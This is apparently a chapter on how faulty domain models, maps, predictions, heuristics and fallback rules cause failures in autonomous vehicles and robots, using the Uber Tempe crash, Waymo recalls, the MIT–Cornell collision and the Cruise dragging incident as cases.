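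The proof covers what the agent does given its beliefs. Like a proof of soundness, it does not show whether those beliefs are true. If the tracking software has lost a cyclist, the agent will pull out and still obey the rule it was proven to follow.

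## Faults in the knowledge base

Fox, Goldberg and colleagues (2005), in *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems*, concluded from experience that most errors found in planning systems are in the domain model rather than the engine. They also wrote that domain models can be inconsistent, incomplete or inaccurate, and that few tools existed for checking them. They gave no error counts, but the Remote Agent's problem reports are consistent with their conclusion.

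### What the engine takes as true

Engineers write action models by hand, often in a standard notation called the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), where the conditions for an action are called preconditions. A car's planner also needs numbers, such as how quickly the brakes can slow the car. At 15 m/s, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² stops in 16 metres. On ice it may manage only 1.5 m/s² and need 75 metres, so a planner whose model leaves out ice will produce plans the car cannot carry out.

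Engineers turn traffic laws into conditions that a program can test. These laws contain exceptions, vary between places and rely on a driver's judgment in phrases such as "where it is safe to do so". Engineers also add rules of courtesy, such as making way for buses. Two reasonable rules written by different people may require opposite actions in a situation that neither author considered.

Maps usually come from a survey. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Vehicle Automation Report* on a fatal crash in 2018 explains how Uber's self-driving division made its maps. People drove a car with sensors along each route and recorded the lane markings, kerbs, signs, signals, gradients and buildings. On later trips, the cars compared their sensor readings with the map to work out where they were. Such a map describes the road as it was on the day of the survey, so roadworks can make it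 wrong overnight.

A planner also needs forecasts of what other people will do. Engineers may write rules for these forecasts, such as that a car in a lane will follow the lane, or train a program on recorded traffic to make them. Either way, the forecast often depends on how the program classifies the road user. It can be wrong for a delivery rider who gets off and pushes her bike across the road, or for a driver who reverses out of a one-way street.

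During the trip, the machine adds beliefs about its current situation. Rakow (2022), in *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems*, separates these from "hard beliefs", which are statements that an engineer builds in or that a trusted source sends during the trip. In her example, a car must turn left across the path of an oncoming car. If the oncoming car is fast, it will have passed before the turn, but if it is slow, the two will collide. The turning car's distance sensor is broken, so it relies on the other car's colour and on a hard belief that red cars are fast and blue cars are slow. From far away, its colour sensor swaps red and blue. When a slow blue car approaches, the turning car therefore believes that the other car is red and fast, and that turning is safe.

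That belief is false, yet it is consistent with every statement in the knowledge base. It does no harm in Rakow's example only because the sensor works properly at close range and corrects the belief before the car has to decide.

### One missing precondition

Suppose a hospital robot with a wheeled base and one arm has to take a tray from the kitchen to a ward. It starts in the kitchen with its arm folded and its hand empty. An engineer gives the planner this domain model:

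| Action | Possible when | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the tray | The tray is in the same room and the hand is empty | The robot holds the tray, with its arm extended |
| Fold the arm | The arm is extended | The arm is folded |
| Drive to another room | A corridor joins the two rooms | The robot is in the other room |
| Put down the tray | The robot holds the tray | The tray is in that room and the hand is empty |

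The engineer forgot to include a precondition in the model, that driving also requires a folded arm. The planner therefore returns a plan to pick up the tray, drive to the ward and put the tray down. Every action is possible when its turn comes, and the tray reaches the ward, but in the corridor the robot's arm sticks out half a metre in front of its base, level with the face of a patient in a wheelchair. With the precondition added, even the shortest plan includes folding the arm before the robot sets off.

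The planner is sound, and a plan validator would accept the dangerous plan too. The faulty model also allows the four-step plan, but folding the arm adds a step and brings no benefit that the model can represent. A planner that looks for the shortest plan will therefore choose the dangerous one every time.

An unnecessary precondition is easier to notice than a missing one. If the engineer had required an empty corridor, the robot would often stand idle in the kitchen, and the staff would soon complain. If the engineer forgot to require that the robot retract its arm before driving, it would still deliver trays on time, and nobody might notice the fault until the arm hit somebody in the corridor.

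### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's own driving software, hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). The road was dry and lit, and had no pedestrian crossing at that point. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs how the software represented the situation in the last seconds before the impact.

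The software classed each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its recorded positions and a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a lane, for example, generally got the goal of following that lane. Objects classed as "other" got no goal, and the software assumed they would stay where they were. Pedestrians away from a marked crossing got no goal either, but the software could still predict from their speed that they would cross, provided it kept classing them as pedestrians. It never classed the woman as a pedestrian. Whenever it changed an object's class, it stopped using the positions recorded before the change.

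| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
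| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software tracked the woman for the last 5.6 seconds before impact but did not recognise that she was walking across the road. Detecting this requires comparing at least two of her positions, and the software discarded the earlier ones each time it reclassified her. Even when it kept one classification long enough to build up a new history, it predicted that she would move along the neighbouring lane, because that was the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles.

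Because of those wrong predictions, the car did not brake in time to stop normally. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It was still about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before the impact, when the software predicted that the "bicycle" would continue along the next lane.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object to the right, but by 1.2 seconds there was no longer room. Avoiding a collision now required harder braking than the limits allowed, which Uber's design defined as an emergency. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently when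 it didn't need to. The operator got no warning when the delay began. When it ended, the software could no longer avoid a collision within its limits. It was designed to use maximum braking only if it could still prevent a collision, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown instead.

Removing the delay alone would have made little difference. By a rough calculation, a car that started to brake 1.2 seconds before impact, but still limited how quickly braking could increase, would have hit the woman at about 35 mph. Braking at the full 7 m/s² from that moment would have reduced the impact speed to below 20 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could increase, and let the software brake hard even when that could only make a collision less severe.

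In the LAAS classification, the missing goal for people who cross outside a crosswalk is a neglected situation. Uber knew about jaywalkers. Its training course taught operators to watch for them, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them during tests. The changing object classes came from perception, so they were false dynamic knowledge that the planner received from outside. Dropping the recorded positions was a design fault in inference, because the program worked as intended but discarded evidence it needed. The braking delay and the rule against braking hard only to reduce an impact were faulty decision criteria, because they gave more weight to avoiding needless braking than to reducing the speed of a collision.

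The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Volvo's own automatic braking was also off, because Uber and Volvo considered it incompatible with Uber's system. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking system avoided a collision in 17, and in the other three the car hit her at under 10 mph.

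Uber changed its software to keep an object's recorded positions when its classification changed, and to allow for pedestrians who cross anywhere. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a later version recognised the woman 88 metres away and braked in time. The result supports the diagnosis of this crash but is weak evidence about other gaps in the model, because the engineers already knew what situation they were simulating. Uber's cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times before the crash exposed this gap.

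### School buses, closed lanes and floods

Companies that run driverless taxis in the United States write short reports on safety defects for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. In its reports on school buses, roadworks and floods, Waymo left the space for the cause blank, so assigning these faults to a branch of the classification takes some inference.

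A US school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm while children get on or off, and every state requires other drivers to stop. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for school buses, then drove on while the signals were still on. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced this to a feature that kept its cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and needing to move.

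The feature predated the violations, which appeared only after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how Waymo's cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car as blocking a school bus that had stopped for children. The decision criteria could already rank clearing the way above waiting for children, but this fault had no effect until another part of the software changed. The rules for clearing the way and for waiting might each have passed a test on their own. Waymo counted 12 citations and no collisions, and updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November.

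The fix did not end the violations. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October, after a media report about a Waymo car that did not stay stopped for a school bus. According to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*, the school district in Austin, Texas, knew of 20 incidents that school year by 5 December, and the twentieth citation came after Waymo said it had solved the problem.

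The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes another case in Austin, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The car had stopped correctly, but then received a false answer from a source its designers had designed it to trust. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that by November 2026 NHTSA was examining whether the 2025 update had failed, and that most of the violations dated from after it.

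Maps can go out of date when roadworks begin. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six incidents in April 2026 in which Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. The works were planned, so correct information existed before the cars arrived. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the zones, had wrongly given priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Failing to recognise a zone left a fact missing from the knowledge base, whereas the wrong priority is a fault in the decision criteria.

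Waymo improved the software, changed its operations to better identify planned works, and began returning to freeways on 25 June. In November, California barred its cars from the state's freeways after more of them entered construction zones, and Waymo issued another recall, according to The Straits Times.

A car can also have correct information and respond to it wrongly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross. It slowed down but kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's interim remedy was to change its maps and add weather restrictions to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. This narrowed the operational design domain while engineers worked on a permanent repair.

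Some recalls concern beliefs the software formed correctly and then lost. The robotaxi company Zoox reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) that in rare cases a car could stop detecting a person lying next to it and drive off. One of Waymo's November 2026 recalls followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic by hand. According to *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a summary of the filing on the car enthusiasts' site AutoSpies, the car stopped as the officer ordered. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and the car rolled forward because the junction looked clear. An order to stop still applies when the officer is out of sight, so engineers have to specify both how the software forms a belief and how long that belief should last.

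### When two layers hold different models

The planner and the programs beneath it may each have a model of the same world, and these models can conflict even if each is reasonable on its own. Engineers call this a semantic mismatch. Suppose the program that steers the hospital robot's base looks for a clear path 60 cm wide because its author assumed the arm would always be folded. Suppose also that the planner's author didn't mention the arm in the driving action, assuming the steering program would check for anything the robot might hit. The robot then drives down the corridor with its arm extended.

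Mismatches between the planner and the executive often involve terms that seem too simple to define. A planner may treat "stopped" as a speed of exactly zero, while the executive reports that the car has stopped at any speed below 0.5 m/s. If the next step in the plan is to open the doors, a passenger may step out of a moving car. Similarly, if the planner allows four seconds for a lane change but the executive continues until the car is centred in its new lane, every later step may start late.

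The person who writes a model can misunderstand the engine in the same way. At Fox and colleagues' workshop, Marcel Becker and Douglas Smith described Planware, a tool that turns a user's model of tasks and resources into a scheduling program. The program runs an auction in which resources, such as aircraft, bid for tasks. A user who doesn't know this may write an accurate model that the scheduler handles unexpectedly. Becker and Smith reported that users with some understanding of how Planware translates models got the best results, and proposed a simulator to show other users the bidding step by step.

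One remedy is to give all the layers a common model. The Remote Agent's three engines had separate models, and NASA researchers later designed an architecture called IDEA in which planning and execution share one modelling language. A common model removes many chances for inconsistency between layers, but a mistake in it affects every layer.

### Checking rules, models and maps

Cesta, Finzi and colleagues (2010), in *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system*, distinguish validation, which means checking whether a model accurately represents what human experts know and want, from verification, which means checking whether the system meets its stated requirements. Programs can help with both, but a person still has to judge whether a model describes the real world.

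Some of the earliest checks come from expert systems, programs that gave advice by applying large sets of if-then rules. In the early 1980s, Motoi Suwa, Carlisle Scott and Edward Shortliffe wrote a checker for ONCOCIN, a program at Stanford that advised on cancer chemotherapy. The checker arranged the rules in tables, with a row for each combination of conditions. The rules were incomplete if a combination had no rule, and inconsistent if two rules gave different advice for the same combination.

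A table for school buses might cover four yes-or-no questions: whether the red lights are flashing, whether the stop arm is out, whether the car is facing the bus and whether a barrier divides the road. That gives 16 rows, and a program can confirm that each has exactly one instruction. If another rule required the car to make way for buses, the program would detect that both the table and that rule applied to a car waiting in front of a stopped school bus. Waymo's recall involved a similar conflict. But a program can find such conflicts only if engineers have written both rules explicitly, and Waymo's cars acted on a prediction as well as on rules.

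Engineers can also run a model checker on a domain model. Cesta and colleagues note that researchers did this with the models behind the Remote Agent's planner and Livingstone. Given the property that the hospital robot must never drive with its arm extended, the checker would quickly return the first two steps of the dangerous plan. But an engineer who had thought of that danger would probably have already included the precondition, so it helps to have somebody else write the properties.

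Space missions often use timelines, which describe the state of each part of a system over time instead of listing actions. Cesta and colleagues built a planner called MrSPOCK that arranges months of work for Mars Express, a European probe in orbit around Mars. Its main timeline shows when the probe observes the planet, communicates with Earth, undergoes maintenance or turns. Maintenance takes 90 minutes around the point of the orbit farthest from Mars, and the probe can communicate only when a ground station is available. To verify a plan, a program checks that the model allows each change of state, that each state lasts an allowed length of time, and that linked timelines match. The group used two existing tools, NuSMV and UPPAAL, to add checks on both the model and the plans.

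However, some of MrSPOCK's knowledge is outside its domain model. Consecutive maintenance sessions must be two to five orbits apart, but only the program that builds the plan enforces this rule. A checker that relied on the domain model alone could accept a plan with maintenance on every orbit.

Operators can check whether a map is out of date by comparing it with what passing cars observe. If the map shows a stop sign and a car detects none, either the map is out of date or the car has missed the sign, perhaps because a parked lorry was hiding it. If cars miss one sign in ten and their misses are independent, three cars in a row would miss the same sign only once in a thousand times, so three reports would be good grounds for correcting the map. But the misses may not be independent, since a lorry that stays all morning hides the sign from every car. Waiting for three reports also means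 that at least three cars drive past with a map that may be wrong.

Diagnosis programs repair a robot's beliefs while it runs. Suppose the hospital robot believes it is holding the tray, but the motors in its arm register no load. The tray may have slipped, someone may have taken it, or the load sensor may have failed. The program looks for the fewest assumptions it can drop to make the beliefs agree with the observations, and it may have the robot run a test, such as pointing a camera at its hand. Each layer of a robot usually has its own representation of the world and its own way of handling faults. Steinbauer-Wagner, Fürbaß and colleagues (2024), in *A Hierarchical Monitoring and Diagnosis System for Autonomous Robots*, argue that a program can detect some problems only by combining information from several layers. They propose passing observations and diagnoses between the layers and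 present a prototype architecture that does this.

### Why a model cannot be shown to be complete

The school bus table is complete for its four questions, but it has no column for a police officer who waves traffic past a broken-down bus. The checker can't flag a column that nobody thought to include. Smoke may be left out in the same way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) records that Zoox recalled 105 vehicles in July 2026 because their software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at emergency scenes.

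Other checks have similar limits. If the hospital robot's model didn't include the arm, a model checker would find nothing wrong with the way the robot drives. Comparing a map with observations reveals changes only in the kinds of features the map records. A diagnosis program may detect that its beliefs conflict with its observations but lack the concept that would explain why.

Rakow proved that a program can determine whether a machine could achieve its goals by always choosing the action it believes is best. The proof takes a finite description of the world as given, but Rakow notes that engineers sometimes have to revise that description.

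John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called a related difficulty the qualification problem. Even an everyday action depends on an open-ended list of conditions. To drive safely down the corridor, the hospital robot needs a folded arm, a dry floor, no cable across its path, and no patient reaching out to take something from the tray. Engineers have to stop adding conditions at some point, and they may discover a missing one only through an accident, because no number of successful trips can prove that the list is complete.

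Designers have to choose how the machine treats anything its model doesn't cover. Uber's designers set their software to classify objects it could not identify as "other" and to treat them as if they would not move.

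## Heuristics and fallback reactions in adverse situations

Uber's software used a heuristic when it assumed that unidentified objects would stay where they were. This assumption was correct for objects such as litter bins, and it meant the software didn't have to predict a path for every bin and traffic cone. Engineers need such shortcuts, but most heuristics depend on normal conditions, so they tend to fail in adverse situations.

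Four kinds of heuristics and fallback reactions are common. A pruning rule drops options or objects before the search evaluates them. A cost weight sets how much one aim counts against another when the planner scores its plans. A threshold or timer turns a measurement into a yes-or-no decision. A fallback manoeuvre is a preset reaction that takes over when planning fails or a particular event occurs.

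| Heuristic | What it saves | What it assumes | What happens if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning rule: ignore vehicles outside the lane | Forecasts for most of the objects in view | Vehicles outside the lane will stay outside it | The car pulls away as another vehicle cuts in |
| Cost weight: crossing the centre line counts nine times as much as passing too close | A fresh comparison of the risks on each street | The oncoming lane is always dangerous | The car squeezes past a van although the other lane is empty |
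| Threshold: treat anything slower than 3 m/s as stationary | False alarms from noisy sensors | Slow objects will not get in the way | The car turns across the front of a creeping vehicle |
| Fallback manoeuvre: pull over after a minor collision | Planning with sensors or software that may be faulty | The road around and under the car is clear | The car moves when it should stay still |

### When one weight outvotes another

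Skynet, a driverless Chevrolet Tahoe that Cornell University entered in a 2007 race, chose its path by minimising a sum of penalties. Fletcher, Teller and colleagues (2008), in *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened*, give the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

J = α₁Σc² + α₂Σ(Δc)² + α₃Σ(w − w*)² + α₄Σq + α₅Σa² − α₆Σv

Here c is the curvature of the path at each point, Δc is the change in curvature from one point to the next, and w − w* is the sideways distance from a target line. The variable q is the shortfall from the desired spacing to obstacles, a is acceleration, and v is speed, which is rewarded instead of penalized. The engineers chose each weight α. The planner also had hard limits, such as a minimum distance from obstacles, and the weights determined which of the remaining paths it chose.

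A smaller example shows how a weight can cause trouble. Suppose a car passing the delivery van will clear it by 0.3 metres if it stays just inside its own lane, and every metre it moves over the centre line adds a metre to the gap. The engineers would like a gap of 1.3 metres in case the van's driver opens the door. If the car moves x metres over the line, the gap falls short by 1 − x metres, and the planner minimises Lx² + P(1 − x)², where L is the lane-keeping weight and P the proximity weight.

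| Distance over the line | Gap to the van | Cost with L = 9, P = 1 | Cost with L = 1, P = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.3 m | 1.00 | 9.00 |
| 0.1 m | 0.4 m | **0.90** | 7.30 |
| 0.5 m | 0.8 m | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.9 m | 1.2 m | 7.30 | **0.90** |
| 1.0 m | 1.3 m | 9.00 | 1.00 |

The car passes 40 centimetres from the van's door with the first pair of weights and 1.2 metres from it with the second. The best value of x is always P/(L + P), so only the ratio of the weights matters. In both cases, the planner has the van's exact position and its arithmetic is correct.

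Giving lane-keeping a heavy weight makes sense when a cyclist is approaching. On an empty road, the same weight protects nobody and still makes the planner pass too close to the van. Engineers could lower the weight whenever the oncoming lane is clear, but the car's behaviour would then also depend on its estimate that the lane is clear, which could be wrong.

### The MIT–Cornell collision

Skynet competed in the Urban Challenge, a race that the US military research agency DARPA held on 3 November 2007 at a former air base in Victorville, California. Eleven driverless vehicles shared the streets with cars driven by people. About four and a half hours into the race, Skynet collided at low speed with Talos, a Land Rover from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Both vehicles had only scrapes and finished the race.

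The two teams studied their logs together and identified three contributing factors. Sensor processing created phantom obstacles in Skynet's software and caused Talos's to miss slow movement. Neither vehicle's software predicted what the other vehicle would do. Motion planning gave too much weight to lane boundaries and too little to nearby vehicles.

Skynet reached the junction first. Its planner had to stay within a lane-shaped area that the software had drawn by joining GPS points with straight lines. On this sharp bend, concrete barriers took up much of that area. Small changes in the barriers' measured position made a path that was possible in one planning round impossible in the next, so the vehicle kept braking. Then the tracking software placed a phantom obstacle in the lane for about two seconds, and Skynet began a fallback sequence called blockage recovery. It reversed by one vehicle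 length and tried the turn again, this time ignoring small obstacles. When the path still looked impossible, it ignored the lane boundaries as well. It could not reverse a second time because of a rule that prevented endless loops, so it stood in the junction while a timer ran.

Talos came up behind Skynet. Because of a bug, its software treated the lane as 3 metres wider than it was, so Talos overtook the DARPA car following Skynet instead of queuing behind it. Talos's obstacle detector reported movement only above 3 m/s, so the software treated Skynet as a stationary object. The software normally kept a zone clear in front of and behind a vehicle, but not inside junctions, on the assumption that objects there were signposts, traffic islands or overhanging trees.

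As Talos began to pass Skynet on the left, Skynet's path became possible again and it moved forward at about 1.5 m/s. Skynet's planner ignored Talos, which was outside Skynet's lane area. Talos had to steer right to stay within the lane boundaries as it entered the next road. About half a second before the impact, Talos's planner could no longer find a safe path. Its emergency plan was to brake as hard as possible and keep the steering from the last workable path, which turned right, towards Skynet.

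The road ahead was one-way, so neither vehicle risked meeting oncoming traffic by crossing a lane boundary. The teams had tuned their vehicles to get into lane quickly for situations such as a qualifying test with heavy traffic, and the tuning stayed in place where it was not needed. Fletcher and colleagues suggest ranking the constraints, so that an emergency plan may cross a lane line to avoid a collision.

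The speed threshold is harder to fix. With a threshold of 1 m/s, the software might have detected that Skynet was moving, but it would also have produced more false alarms, because walls and barriers seem to move as a sensor's viewpoint changes. MIT had earlier tried to recognise vehicles by size and position, but gave this up after the software briefly lost track of a car at a junction, took it for a new arrival when it reappeared, and drove out of turn. Several other teams recorded which stationary objects had moved earlier, which helps with a queuing car but not with one that has been still since it came into view.

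### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, set off from a traffic light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) and threw her into the path of the Cruise car.

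Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes of the crash. It submitted the results to California's utilities regulator, along with a law firm's report on how the company had dealt with officials (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports into a single timeline.

The Cruise car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time the car arrived. The software then predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but did not account for the possibility of one. The Cruise car was travelling at 18.4 mph (30 km/h) when she landed in its lane 6.6 metres ahead, and it hit her 0.78 seconds later.

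Exponent concluded that the car might have been unable to avoid her and that reasonable human drivers would probably have hit her too. Koopman cites Exponent's own calculations, according to which braking the moment she entered the lane would have prevented the impact. A rough check narrowly supports him. After a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car would have needed to brake at about 6.9 m/s², which is close to the limit for many cars on a dry road. It actually sent its first braking command a quarter of a second before the impact and hit her at 18.6 mph.

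| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The software detects a collision and classes it as a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over the woman |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her underneath |
| 3.8 | A wheel slips because her body is resisting the movement |
| Within 5 | Remote workers connect and find the car already moving |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers a second fallback, a stop |
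| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

Cruise's software estimated how severe a collision was and chose its reaction accordingly. The estimate depended partly on what the car had hit and on which side. To classify what the car had hit, the software used a cautious rule that counted anything other than a motor vehicle or large object as a person. This rule correctly counted the woman as a person even though the tracking software had stopped recognising her as a pedestrian.

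To answer the second question, the software looked up where the tracker had placed the woman just before the impact. She was so close to the car that the laser sensors could detect only one of her legs, which was raised and bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and recorded a side collision.

A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. Cruise's rules treated a side collision as less severe, so the car responded with an "outermost lane stop", which moves it to the edge of the road, away from traffic. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the car's position as a place to stop.

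The car drove forward about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) with the woman trapped underneath. When it stopped, a tyre was on at least one of her legs. Koopman writes that the manoeuvre undoubtedly made her injuries much worse. A camera on the left side of the car had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car stopped because of the mismatch in wheel speeds, and without it the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

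Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. In the LAAS classification, the supposed side impact was false dynamic knowledge and the lane edge was a wrong fact in the map. The more serious fault was in the design of the fallback, which relied on both. A fallback runs when something has already gone wrong, so its designers should expect some of the machine's recent information to be false. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

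Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, accusing the company of not disclosing the second movement. The law firm found that Cruise had meant to rely on a full video to show what happened, but a poor internet connection had probably disrupted the video in several meetings, and nobody had described the dragging aloud. More than 100 employees had known about the dragging before those meetings.

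Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. NHTSA's account of the recall quotes the company as saying that a car with the update would have remained stationary on 2 October. Like Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, this statement provides little evidence about other collisions that the software might misclassify.

### Why stopping is not always safe

A fallback aims for a state that engineers call a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the industry standard defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash but, despite the name, does not have to make that risk as low as possible.

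Cruise had five levels of fallback for malfunctions. At the first, the fault was harmless and the car kept working until the end of the day. At the second, it finished its trip under tighter limits and returned for repair. At the third, it pulled over at the side of the road. At the fourth, it slowed gradually to a stop while steering out of places such as junctions, and at the fifth, it braked quickly in its own lane. The levels were based on how well the car could still drive and didn't account for its surroundings. Stopping in the lane may be right on a quiet street but dangerous on a motorway, and pulling over may be right when a camera breaks but wrong after a collision with a pedestrian.

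Cruise had good reasons to prefer pulling over, because its cars had blocked streets and obstructed emergency crews, and the city had complained. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have influenced the design, although neither report establishes that it did. He argues that waiting briefly for remote workers after a collision is worth the disruption to traffic.

Suppose that dragging a trapped person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute. Driving off at once is then better only if the chance that someone is trapped is below one in 1,000. The vehicle had just hit an object that its software's rules counted as a person, so the software had no basis for such a low estimate.

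Waiting for remote help can also cause problems when many cars request it at once, as happened on 20 December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker before crossing. Waymo said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests had created a backlog. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers, and the company suspended its service. It then planned to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively.

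Asking for confirmation works if doubtful situations are rare and cars meet them at different times. Suppose that 600 cars each ask one question an hour and that each answer takes a worker one minute. Ten workers can keep up on average, so a company with 20 on duty has twice as many as it needs. But if a power cut makes all 600 cars ask within ten minutes, the 20 workers need half an hour to answer, and the last cars wait about 20 minutes.

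Human drivers also cope badly with dark traffic lights, but some hesitate and others push through, so the junction usually keeps moving. Cars that run the same software share heuristics and react alike, so an assumption that fails for one car can fail for the whole fleet at once. Adding cars doesn't make such a failure less likely, whereas it would if each car failed independently. However, one update can repair every car, as Cruise's recall was meant to do.

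### How mode-switching logic grows

In many vehicles, mode-switching logic, also called a finite-state machine, decides which fallback applies. The program is always in one mode, such as driving, waiting, passing or reversing, and each mode has a list of events that lead to another. A small machine is easy to draw and check, but the task becomes difficult when problems occur together, because twenty yes-or-no conditions can combine in more than a million ways. The designers have to choose a suitable mode for each combination or assume that the ones they left out won't occur.

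Alice, the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) entry in DARPA's 2005 desert race, used a central module called SuperCon to recover from failures. SuperCon communicated with nearly all the other software and took each module through a series of recovery modes. *Distributed Mission and Contingency Management for the DARPA Urban Challenge*, by Wongpiromsarn and Murray, attributes Alice's failure in that race mainly to SuperCon, which could not respond properly to certain combinations of faults. SuperCon had become so complex that the team had difficulty verifying it.

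For the 2007 race, Caltech divided the handling of failures among several modules. Each module tried its own remedies first and, if they all failed, reported the failure and the reason to the module above. For example, when the path planner found no path, the logic planner above it could allow passing, then reversing, then a smaller distance from obstacles. If none of these worked, the mission planner could choose another route.

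Splitting 24 yes-or-no conditions evenly among three modules can reduce the number of combinations to handle from about 16.8 million to 768 in total. But this holds only if the conditions in different modules don't interact in ways that the failure reports leave out. Wongpiromsarn and Murray acknowledge that defining the interfaces took substantial effort.

In one qualifying test, Alice started between concrete barriers less than a metre away on each side, closer than its normal safety distance allowed. The logic planner accepted a smaller margin only after its more cautious modes had failed. Alice took about five minutes to leave the start area, spent more than ten trying to park, and exceeded the 30-minute limit. The mode logic had worked as its designers intended, and the delay came largely from the distance threshold. The team then reduced the required distance and allowed the vehicle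 to reach each waypoint less precisely. Alice finished its second attempt in 23 minutes.

Alice still didn't get into the race. Burdick, duToit and colleagues report in *Sensing, Navigation and Reasoning Technologies for the DARPA Urban Challenge* that it passed two of the three qualifying tests but did poorly at merging with traffic.

Caltech's design also passed failures to higher-level planners without any measure of uncertainty. If the sensors reported phantom obstacles across the road, the logic planner would try all its modes and report a blocked road, and the mission planner would command a U-turn. Wongpiromsarn and Murray give this example themselves and suggest that the vehicle wait for a better map instead. Skynet's reversal in the junction began with much the same mistake.

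### Defaults, exceptions and plans with branches

A more systematic approach is to write down what the machine should normally do and then list the exceptions. Default logic, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, formalizes this approach. A default is a rule of the form "if A is true, and nothing shows that B is false, conclude C". Unlike ordinary logic, default logic can withdraw a conclusion when it gains new facts, which suits a robot whose information is incomplete.

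*Autonomous Decision-Making with Incomplete Information and Safety Rules based on Non-Monotonic Reasoning* (Vilchis-Medina, Godary-Déjean and Lesire, 2021) applies non-monotonic reasoning to an underwater robot that films fish along straight lines chosen by marine biologists. One default rule is that the robot knows its position well enough to navigate. An exception cancels this rule if the robot has never received a satellite or acoustic position signal. Another default rule shuts the robot down when any safety sensor fails, but an exception can make it surface instead when a particular sensor fails.

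The program repeats the same steps every second.

1. It collects observations and works out what follows from the rules.
2. If the result includes a safety action, the robot carries it out at once.
3. Otherwise the rules select a goal, and an ordinary planner finds a series of actions that achieves it.
4. The program checks the first of those actions against the rules again. If the robot lacks the energy for it, for example, the robot returns to the boat.

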